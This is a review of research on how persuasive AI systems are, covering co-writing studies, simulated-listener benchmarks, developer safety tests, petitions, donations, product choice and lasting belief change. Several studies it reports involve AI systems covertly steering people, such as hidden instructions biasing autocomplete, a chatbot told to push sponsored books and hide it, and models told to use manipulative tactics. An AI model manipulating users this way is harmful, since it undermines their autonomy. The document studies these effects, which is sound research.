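Röttger and colleagues conclude that the persuasive advantage comes from distortion, not from AI assistance itself. But they didn't assign distortion at random, and it tended to be larger when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The high-distortion pairs may therefore contain unusually poor human paragraphs, which almost any competent rewrite would beat. Comparing the AI-assisted paragraphs from the high- and low-distortion pairs would help separate these explanations. If they were equally persuasive, the difference in advantage would come from the human paragraphs.

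The changes in impressions also fit the previous section's evidence that information persuades. In the main study, assisted paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale, but only 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident.

It may be hard to remove the unwanted distortion and keep the changes writers like. In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues had a model write several candidate paragraphs and used reward models to pick the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's. This cut the exaggeration of the writer's stance by 55%, but it also made the paragraphs seem less clear and confident than ordinary AI-assisted ones. The share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The persuasion experiment used only paragraphs from the main study, so it didn't test whether these more faithful paragraphs would be less persuasive.

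### Charity adverts judged by donations

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) compared text written by people, by AI and by both together, and measured donations instead of opinions. They hired people in writing-related jobs, such as journalists, teachers and translators, to write adverts for the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) in English or Spanish. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The assistant could draft text on request, rewrite a passage with a technique such as personal stories or statistics, or continue a sentence by a few words. The most persuasive writers earned bonuses. The model also wrote adverts by itself.

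The researchers then gave 720 people £1.50 each to split between themselves and the WWF after reading an advert or, in the control group, the charity's mission statement. People donated £0.72 on average, and donations did not differ significantly between adverts written by people, by AI or by both together.

The experiment could have missed a useful gain because each group had only 80 readers and no more than 16 adverts. The reported difference between women's and men's donations implies a standard deviation of about £0.54. That gives a margin of error of about £0.17 on the difference between two groups, nearly a quarter of the average donation, before allowing for differences between adverts.

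None of the adverts clearly raised donations above the level for the mission statement, either. If no advert had much effect on giving, donations would have differed little between authors even if one were a better writer. Among readers of English adverts written by people alone, 31% gave nothing, compared with 16% of those who read the mission statement (p = 0.026). No other group stood out, and with this many groups, one such result could easily be due to chance.

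In this experiment, Biswas and colleagues also found that writers' earlier experience with the assistant changed how much they relied on it. Writers who had just used it in Spanish, in which the model is weaker, asked it for an English draft only 10 times in total, while those who started in English asked 28 times. Both groups had the same assistant for the English task. A result for "people with AI" therefore depends partly on how willing those people were to use it.

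### Weak writers and skilled editors

A weak writer has the most to gain from using a model but may also weaken the model's text the most. Suppose AI text moves readers by 9 points, and joint text moves them by the average of what the writer and the AI would each achieve alone, plus 1 point because each corrects some of the other's mistakes.

| Writer | Alone | With AI | Gain over the writer alone | Gain over the better of the two |
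|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 7 | +4 | −2 |
| Average | 7 | 9 | +2 | 0 |
| Strong | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The weak writer gains the most over working alone, but the AI's text would have been 2 points more persuasive without that writer's changes. Without the extra point from correcting mistakes, the strong writer's joint text would score 10, and that writer would do better to ignore the AI. If correcting mistakes added 3 points instead of 1, the average and strong writers' joint texts would each score 2 points higher than the better of the writer's own text and the AI's.

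Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across their experiments. When AI alone did better than people alone, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone (0.37 to 0.71). When people alone did better, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone (0.28 to 0.66). The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to overrule the AI. In another experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%.

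If persuasion follows this pattern, a typical person's edits would now often make an AI message less persuasive, since AI outperformed even elite debaters in the 2026 experiments. But most of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from decision tasks, and the AI's lead in the 2026 experiments came from live conversations, so neither is good evidence about editing a leaflet.

People may also need practice with feedback to become good editors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together when participants learned how their answers had turned out. Someone who edits a persuasive message rarely gets such feedback, because they don't see whether the original would have persuaded readers more.

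There is some evidence that weaker writers gain more from AI, but most of it concerns outcomes other than persuasion. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) had 131 people answer argumentative prompts without help, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. Paragraph suggestions improved the quality of the writing, especially for people who didn't write regularly, while sentence suggestions made no significant difference. The researchers did not measure whether the texts changed anyone's mind.

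Röttger and colleagues found a similar pattern in readers' impressions. AI assistance made writers at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence seem 18.3 points more confident, but those at the 90th percentile only 2.6 points more. Some of this difference could be due to chance, because only about ten readers rated each paragraph and some writers scored low because their readers were harsh. The persuasion results are indirect evidence of the same pattern, since assistance helped most in the pairs where the human paragraph was probably weak.

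None of these experiments tested whether skilled editors make an AI message more or less persuasive. Biswas and colleagues hired people with writing jobs but didn't compare them with less skilled writers. A direct test would recruit skilled and unskilled writers, have each group write alone and edit AI drafts, and include unedited AI drafts for comparison. Suppose the gain from editing AI drafts instead of writing alone is 1.4 points larger for unskilled writers than for skilled ones. With a standard deviation of 14 points, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 3,100 reader ratings for each of the four combinations of writer and method. Röttger and colleagues collected nearly 8,000 for each of their four kinds of paragraph, so such a test is feasible if it also includes enough writers.

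### AI suggestions during a live conversation

A model could also help a human persuader during a conversation. The coached debaters in the 2026 experiments used AI only between conversations. A test of live help could show the persuader suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore. As with written messages, the test would also need one group in which the person worked alone and another in which the AI did.

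At 240 words per minute, a persuader would need about 74 seconds to read a suggested reply of 294 words, the AI's average length in those experiments. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply themselves, so a persuader who sent the suggestion unchanged would be slightly faster and send over five times as much text. But the result would be close to a slow AI's, and researchers would have to record how often persuaders changed suggestions to find out what the person added.

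### Effects on the writer's own opinion

AI can also persuade the person who is writing with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by having 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two used an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

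Whenever a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the assistant began to suggest a continuation, which appeared letter by letter. Participants could accept it one word at a time, ask for another suggestion or keep typing. The model tended to follow the participant's argument, so the software also inserted a hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to bring the model back to its assigned side.

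Independent judges then rated the opinion in each sentence, and the participants answered a survey about their own views. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

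Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, which rules out anchoring. Having two assistants with opposite views also helps, much as Anthropic's opposing claims did, because comparing the two groups cancels out any general effect of using an assistant. But the experiment couldn't show whether the writing itself mattered, because people with an assistant also saw arguments that the control group didn't.

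*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they wrote. Compared with writing alone, the suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of its range. They also moved opinion more than the list did.

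This is evidence that suggestions do more than supply arguments. But people may have paid less attention to a list they saw once than to suggestions that kept appearing as they wrote, so the comparison doesn't show that the act of writing made the difference.

About 30% of the people shown suggestions didn't accept any of them, and their opinions shifted too. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this subgroup may have differed from the control group from the start. If the result is right, seeing suggestions can influence people even if they accept none, and counting accepted words would understate an assistant's influence.

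The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while those of the control group did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately after it, but neither reduced the shift.

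Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Researchers therefore can't measure the effect by asking writers whether the assistant changed their minds.

Psychologists have several explanations for why writing something can change a person's beliefs. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the arguments they used easier to remember. According to Dolan, the experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart.

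*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the order in which ideas arrive also matters. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas supplied by an opinionated assistant. For example, someone who sees both benefits and harms in social media might sincerely accept five suggestions about its benefits and never write about the harms. Researchers could test this by having people list their own arguments before the assistant appears. If their opinions then shifted less, the assistant's influence would have come partly from crowding out ideas they already had.

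## Tests that replace human listeners with models

Human experiments on persuasion are slow and expensive, and ethics limits what researchers can try. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, note that they could not justify causing participants real harm to measure harmful manipulation. If a language model replaces the human listener, researchers can test a new persuader within hours, on any subject, without misleading anyone. The results are useful only if they predict how people would respond, and so far there is little evidence that they do.

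### A model that reports its own opinion

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the listener and reports its own change of opinion. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, used one in a test that works as follows:

1. The persuadee states its view of a claim and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support).
2. The persuader argues for the claim, whatever its own view.
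3. The persuadee replies with a new rating, and the two continue to alternate. If the rating reaches 5, the exchange stops early.
4. The software restates the claim and asks the persuadee for a final decision and rating.

The researchers count every message as a turn, so their single-turn test has three turns: an opening view, one argument and a final decision. The multi-turn test has nine, which gives the persuader up to four arguments.

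The score is the change in rating as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

if the rating rises: score = (final − first) / (5 − first)

if the rating falls: score = (final − first) / (first − 1)

A rise from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, or 0.67. Under this scaling, a smaller change can score higher than a larger one. A persuadee that moves one step from 4 to 5 scores 1, while one that moves three steps from 1 to 4 scores 0.75. Random changes in rating can also look like persuasion. If a persuadee that starts at 4 is equally likely to go up or down a step, its average score is +0.33. The average is −0.33 for one that starts at 2. Every persuader faces the same first ratings from a given persuadee, so this matters less for ranking persuaders than for ranking models by how easily they are persuaded.

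The claims included 961 matters of opinion and 817 wrong answers to factual questions. On matters of opinion, persuaders did better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one, and most made their largest gains with their first two arguments. Both tests used the same opening arguments, so the difference comes from the later turns. In the longer exchanges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive and beat Claude 3 Haiku by about 30%. The number of turns also changed which models were easiest to persuade. GPT-4o was comparatively hard to persuade with one argument, but in longer exchanges it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

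The test has no neutral conversation to show how far ratings drift without any argument, and there is some sign that they do drift. When the researchers asked the five persuadee models to rate the same claims five more times, four of the models gave nearly the same answer each time, but that answer matched their first rating in the test only 57% to 75% of the time.

The two models can also end up agreeing on a different claim. In one exchange, Claude 3 Haiku had to argue that a watched pot never boils, but ended up arguing only that the wait feels longer. Llama 3.3 70B agreed and raised its rating to 5, which would have counted as complete success if the test had ended there. The software then restated the original claim, and the rating fell to 1.

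To check the ratings, 12 graduate students read 125 conversations and judged whether the persuadee agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgements matched the model's own ratings 76% of the time. The ratings therefore mostly fit what the persuadee wrote, but this doesn't show that a person would have responded the same way.

### A model that judges the conversation

Researchers can have another model score a conversation instead of asking the person being persuaded. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. The debate topics came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the listener, following a personality profile that the persuader could not see. The same model also scored each conversation from 1 to 9 on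 its quality, on how well the persuader tailored its arguments, and on persuasive effect.

Ten models scored between 6.0 and 8.3 for quality in the three settings. Their average scores for effect were lower, from 4.1 for Qwen3-8B to 5.8 for GPT-5.1.

In a separate analysis, five models debated for six turns, each consisting of a persuader's message and a reply. The judge scored the first turn alone, then the first two together, and so on. The stronger models' effect scores kept rising, while the weaker models' levelled off earlier. Tailoring scores stopped rising before effect scores. Smaller models sometimes repeated themselves, which lowered their quality and tailoring scores but not always their effect scores. This method tracks a conversation without interrupting the persuadee for ratings, as PersuasionTrace did with people. However, the judge may score longer transcripts higher just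 because they contain more arguments.

Han and colleagues checked the judge on real ChangeMyView threads, where the original poster awards a "delta" to replies that changed their view. Given one successful and one unsuccessful dialogue, the judge gave the successful one the higher effect score about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the simulated listener rewrote the poster's last message, the figure fell to 67%, or 61% if the listener had no personality profile. The benchmark depends on both the judge and the simulated listener. The judge can evidently detect persuasion in a person's reply, but the listener is poor at predicting that reply.

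In another check, five people held 50 conversations with one persuader model, and simulated listeners given the same people's profiles held 50 matching conversations. The judge's effect scores for the two sets had a correlation of 0.45. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.20 to 0.65, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person taking part several times. The researchers also relied on the judge's scores for the human conversations instead of the participants' own ratings of their opinions.

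Ψ-Bench probably overstates the value of personal information. Showing persuaders the listener's profile raised their effect scores by 18% on average, whereas personal information raised the effect on real people by about 5% in the *Levers* experiments. The model playing the listener in Ψ-Bench follows that same profile, so a persuader that sees it learns far more about its listener than it would learn about a real person from a few facts.

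### Comparisons with successful human text

Some tests use human-written text whose past success is known. According to Bozdag and colleagues, one task in PersuasionBench, a 2024 benchmark by Singh and colleagues, is to rewrite low-engagement tweets to make them more persuasive. Engagement is real behaviour and costs almost nothing to collect. But people often like a tweet because they already agree with it, so engagement is weak evidence of persuasion.

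OpenAI also used ChangeMyView, but to compare its models' replies with human replies from the forum. Human raters judged how persuasive the replies were, not whether their own opinions had changed. AiNews' *OpenAI’s AI Models Are Now More Persuasive Than Most Reddit Users* reports that o3-mini was more persuasive than 82% of randomly selected human replies. A percentile can make a small advantage sound large. If replies varied in true effect as much as the messages in the 720-message study described earlier, a reply at the 82nd percentile would move opinion only about 3 points further than an average one.

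OpenAI's (2024) system card for its model o1, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, includes MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword without making it suspicious. According to Sherwood News, o1 succeeded against GPT-4o about 50% of the time before safety measures and 40% after them. The result depends on how easily GPT-4o can be tricked, and the game doesn't measure changes of opinion.

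### Formal logic and crowd ratings

A debater can sound convincing and still argue badly. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared how well debaters argued with how convincing they sounded, ranking them first by formal rules and then by crowd ratings. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare.

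Software kept a record of the claims each side had committed to. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own, and debates that ran too long were draws. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements in all. The researchers converted both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength θ such that

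probability that A beats B = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

The AI systems took the top nine places in the crowd ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first and five students were in the top ten. The version of GPT-4o that the crowd ranked first came 13th in the formal ranking, while the student the crowd ranked last came 10th.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that fluent argument and sound argument are different things. That may be true, but their formal ranking is weak evidence for it because debaters in effect decided for themselves whether they had lost. Someone who never concedes can't lose, however bad their arguments, and a model trained to be agreeable may concede too soon. The students also had only about five debates each. If every debate were a coin toss, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the 13 students won all five. Neither ranking measures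 whether anyone changed their mind.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All the tests described so far give the model a goal, but Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied ordinary requests for information or advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations into opening questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. A model also played the user, in one of 15 styles such as argumentative or emotional. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies, using a list of 40 techniques.

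| | AI replies | Human replies on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| At least one persuasive technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |

People used negative emotion and personal testimony more often than the models did. The subject also mattered. In conversations about mental health, 53% of AI replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. The table excludes the half of the 6,000 conversations in which the researchers told the models to be persuasive. In those conversations, appeals to logic were more common, and prompts for the user to reflect were 17.6 percentage points less common, appearing in 3.7% of replies.

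The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the definition of persuasion is very broad. Giving a reason for advice counts as an appeal to logic, so almost any helpful answer would count as persuasion. Length may also explain part of the gap. If each sentence had a 40% chance of containing a technique, 64% of two-sentence comments and 99% of ten-sentence replies would contain at least one.

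Counting techniques also doesn't measure their effect, as Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge. In Google DeepMind's experiments with people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The audit is better suited to comparing which techniques models use. For example, Qwen3 used more praise and emotional support than the other models, and Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence.

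### Do the scores predict human opinion change?

In 2024, Anthropic tried to measure how far models' own views shifted after they read an argument, but the models' scores matched human ratings poorly. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments, may agree too readily with whatever they read, and may lack the understanding of social situations needed to judge persuasion.

Bozdag and colleagues later showed three models pairs of arguments for the same claim, taken from Anthropic's data, and asked which was more persuasive. GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6% and Llama 3 70B 49.3%, so none did much better than guessing. A model they trained to judge persuasiveness, using 10,000 artificial examples, did no better, at 47.2%.

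Noise in the human ratings explains some of this failure, because only three people read each argument. If the arguments varied in true strength as much as the messages in the 720-message study, a judge that knew the true strength of every argument would agree with the human ratings in only about 65% of pairs, and its scores would correlate with those ratings at only about 0.4. Noise may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's poor correlation too. But noise can't explain all of the three models' failure, because in pairs whose human ratings differed by more than one step, such a judge would agree with the ratings about 80% of the time, and the models agreed only about 55% of the time.

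Moore and colleagues found a different weakness in simulated persuadees. They compared three kinds:

- an ordinary model with a prompt to play the listener
- a model whose prompt also included a map of related beliefs
- a Bayesian network, in which software stores beliefs as linked probabilities and updates them after each argument, while a model writes the replies

The researchers tested each listener model against GPT-5 and against a trivial persuader that only repeated, every turn, either that the proposition was true or that it was false. On a 0–100 scale, the trivial persuader moved the ordinary model 7.6 points further than GPT-5 did, and moved the model with the belief map 9.8 points further. It moved the Bayesian version 6.9 points less than GPT-5 did. In one example about internet censorship, repetition moved the ordinary model by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than 1.

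This weakness can badly distort a ranking. When Moore and colleagues ranked the trivial persuader against five recent models, it came second with the ordinary persuadee, first with the belief map and last with the Bayesian version. They did not test the trivial persuader on people, but it would be very surprising if bare repetition persuaded people better than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7.

It is less clear whether the Bayesian version behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary model, but these scores depend on another model's judgment. A more direct check compared the simulated beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian version and 0.145 for each of the others. Using one person's beliefs to predict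 another's gave an error of 0.151. The three simulators were about equally accurate on this check, although two of them were swayed by simple repetition. The people in the check had all talked to GPT-5, so it didn't test how a simulator would respond to a much worse persuader.

Models can learn to predict human opinion change from the right data. In the *Levers* experiments, a reward model trained on conversations with people chose replies that made open models more persuasive to new participants. This is better evidence than any of the benchmarks above provides, but it shows only that the model could pick better replies within a conversation, not that it could rank different persuaders.

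### Testing the same persuaders on people and models

The most useful validation would test the same persuaders on people and on simulated persuadees, then compare how the persuaders rank in each case. The checks so far fall well short of this.

| Test | Comparison with people | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *Persuade Me if You Can* | Ranked three Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's readers | A random order would match one time in six |
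| Ψ-Bench | 50 pairs of conversations | Only one persuader |
| PersuasionTrace | Final beliefs of 76 people | Only one persuader |

The number of persuaders matters more than the number of conversations. If human and simulated results correlated at 0.8 across five persuaders, the 95% interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, so the simulator might be useless. With 20 persuaders, it would run from 0.55 to 0.92. The 20 should range from the trivial persuader and small open models to current models with several prompts.

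Each persuader also needs enough human listeners. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 14 points after adjustment for first ratings, 200 people per persuader would give each average a standard error of about 1 point. If the persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, even a perfect simulator would correlate with the human results at about 0.89. A study of 20 persuaders would need 4,000 people, plus a control group to measure the size of the effects as well as their order. A cheaper first step would be to test simulated persuadees on the open models from the *Levers* experiments, whose effects on people are already known.

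Researchers would have to repeat the validation as models change, especially if developers train persuasive models against the simulator. Such training rewards whatever persuades the simulated listener, which could include tricks like repetition that don't work on people.

Even an imperfect simulator could help researchers decide what to test on people. Suppose the true effects of 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and simulated scores correlate with them at only 0.3. By the earlier formula for reward models, the prompt with the highest simulated score would on average be about 1.1 points more persuasive than one picked at random (1.87 × 0.3 × 2). Researchers could then measure that prompt's effect in a human experiment.

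### What developers test before release

Google DeepMind has used human participants. The results in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro came from nine studies on public policy, finance and health that Akbulut and colleagues describe. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up. The team argues that benchmarks are not enough to measure manipulation because it succeeds only when a person changes their view.

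OpenAI's main safety framework no longer covers persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

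The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes seven points, on subjects such as cybersecurity, alignment and resistance to misuse, but none about persuasion. OpenAI may still have run a persuasion test, since an overview can leave out routine results.

Anthropic's 2024 study used human readers, but it was a research project and did not describe tests that a model must pass before release. The company said at the time that it was extending the work to conversations. It also prohibited using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying.

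Outside researchers have tested models from all three companies for their willingness to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extreme positions, including ones related to radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Automated tests are better suited to measuring willingness than opinion change, because willingness can be judged from what the model writes, without knowing how a person reacts. But these tests don't measure ability, so a model that refuses the requests could still be highly persuasive if someone got around its refusals.

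## From stated opinions to actions and lasting change

Most of the experiments described so far end with the persuadee giving a rating a few minutes after the persuasion. But a charity needs donations, a campaign needs votes on election day, and a health agency needs people to get vaccinated. A rating of 62 instead of 50 helps them little if the person doesn't act on it, is back at 50 a month later, said 62 only to be polite, or would never have started the conversation without being paid.

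### Donations and petitions

The fourth of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus persuadees gave to Save the Children. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence of the £1 bonus (16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-pence difference (11.3 to 18.1). If the difference is right, AI could be about 2 to 11 times as effective, depending on where the canvassers' true effect falls in its interval.

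Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did (by 6.0 percentage points), and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. However, the researchers had given participants the money to donate, so a gain of 21 pence out of a pound is poor evidence about how many people would agree to a monthly payment.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of actions in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. People in the treatment group talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, pig farming or child poverty. They counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and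 submitted the form. A control group chatted about a neutral subject.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Chose the organisation over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of a bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 points | not measured |

In the first experiment, people could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition. AI therefore had a clear effect on quick actions, but a much smaller one on this more tedious task.

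### When opinions and actions come apart

The petition experiments also measured how much people supported the petition, and the researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight prompts in the second.

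These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. The 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so the two effects could be moderately or even strongly related. The results for individual prompts are better evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. In the first experiment, a prompt to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the gains in signatures were almost the same (12 and 13 points).

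In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best at changing opinions, but it increased signatures the least of the eight prompts, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. The most effective prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose, which added 23.7 points. *Levers* found the reverse for opinions, with a prompt to use facts beating one that let the model choose its strategy.

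One likely reason is that the people who change their opinions are mostly not the people who act. In an exploratory analysis, the change in opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Supporters already largely agreed with the petition but may not have signed it. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. A study that records only opinions will mostly miss mobilisation.

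Ranking prompts, models or formats by how much they change opinions may therefore give the wrong order for how much they change actions. In the 2026 experiments, AI outperformed professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising donations, but the researchers used a different prompt for donations, which they chose because it had worked for actions.

Beliefs can also change without much effect on what people tell others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Their arguments against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, but their arguments for it made little difference to the posts. Based on the belief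 changes alone, one would have expected the conversations promoting a theory to do much more harm to the posts.

### Choosing a product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who were not influenced would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, the experiment's baseline.

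| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

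Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Listing sponsored books first made little difference, so almost all of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Only 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Most people valued the book at less than a dollar, which suggests that the chatbot was influencing a choice they cared little about. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can sell people something expensive or unwanted. The effect could still be large for a bookseller. If about 35% of people kept their book whether or not it was sponsored, about 21 of every 100 shoppers would keep a sponsored book after using the persuasive chatbot, compared with about 8 after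 using the search engine.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. That is roughly one in seven of the people who had first chosen to keep it, so most still wanted the book after the disclosure.

### Candidate preference

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on a choice people care about. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway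 voters*, voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less.

Stating a preference between candidates is closer to voting than stating an opinion about a policy, but it's still a survey answer. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check how each participant voted. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

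Voting also differs from the other actions because it may happen weeks after the conversation. A signature or donation made just after a conversation counts even if the person loses interest the next day. A person who talks to a chatbot in September and votes in November will hear from both campaigns in between, so the chatbot affects their vote only if some of its effect lasts until then.

### How long the change lasts

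The best-known evidence of lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 on the 0–100 scale would typically drop to 64. In the first of the paper's two studies, the effect was still there ten days and two months later.

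In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data that September, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second (*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). The reduction in conspiracy beliefs is still about 20% and lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

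In a later experiment, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested whether the effect would extend to an event that hadn't yet happened. People who held conspiratorial views about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump had a five-turn conversation with a model, which reduced those beliefs (d = 0.38). Two months later, after a second attempt on his life, they were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about it. Nobody had asked them about that event before, so they can't have been repeating an earlier answer. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, says such work aims to counter theories before they become entrenched.

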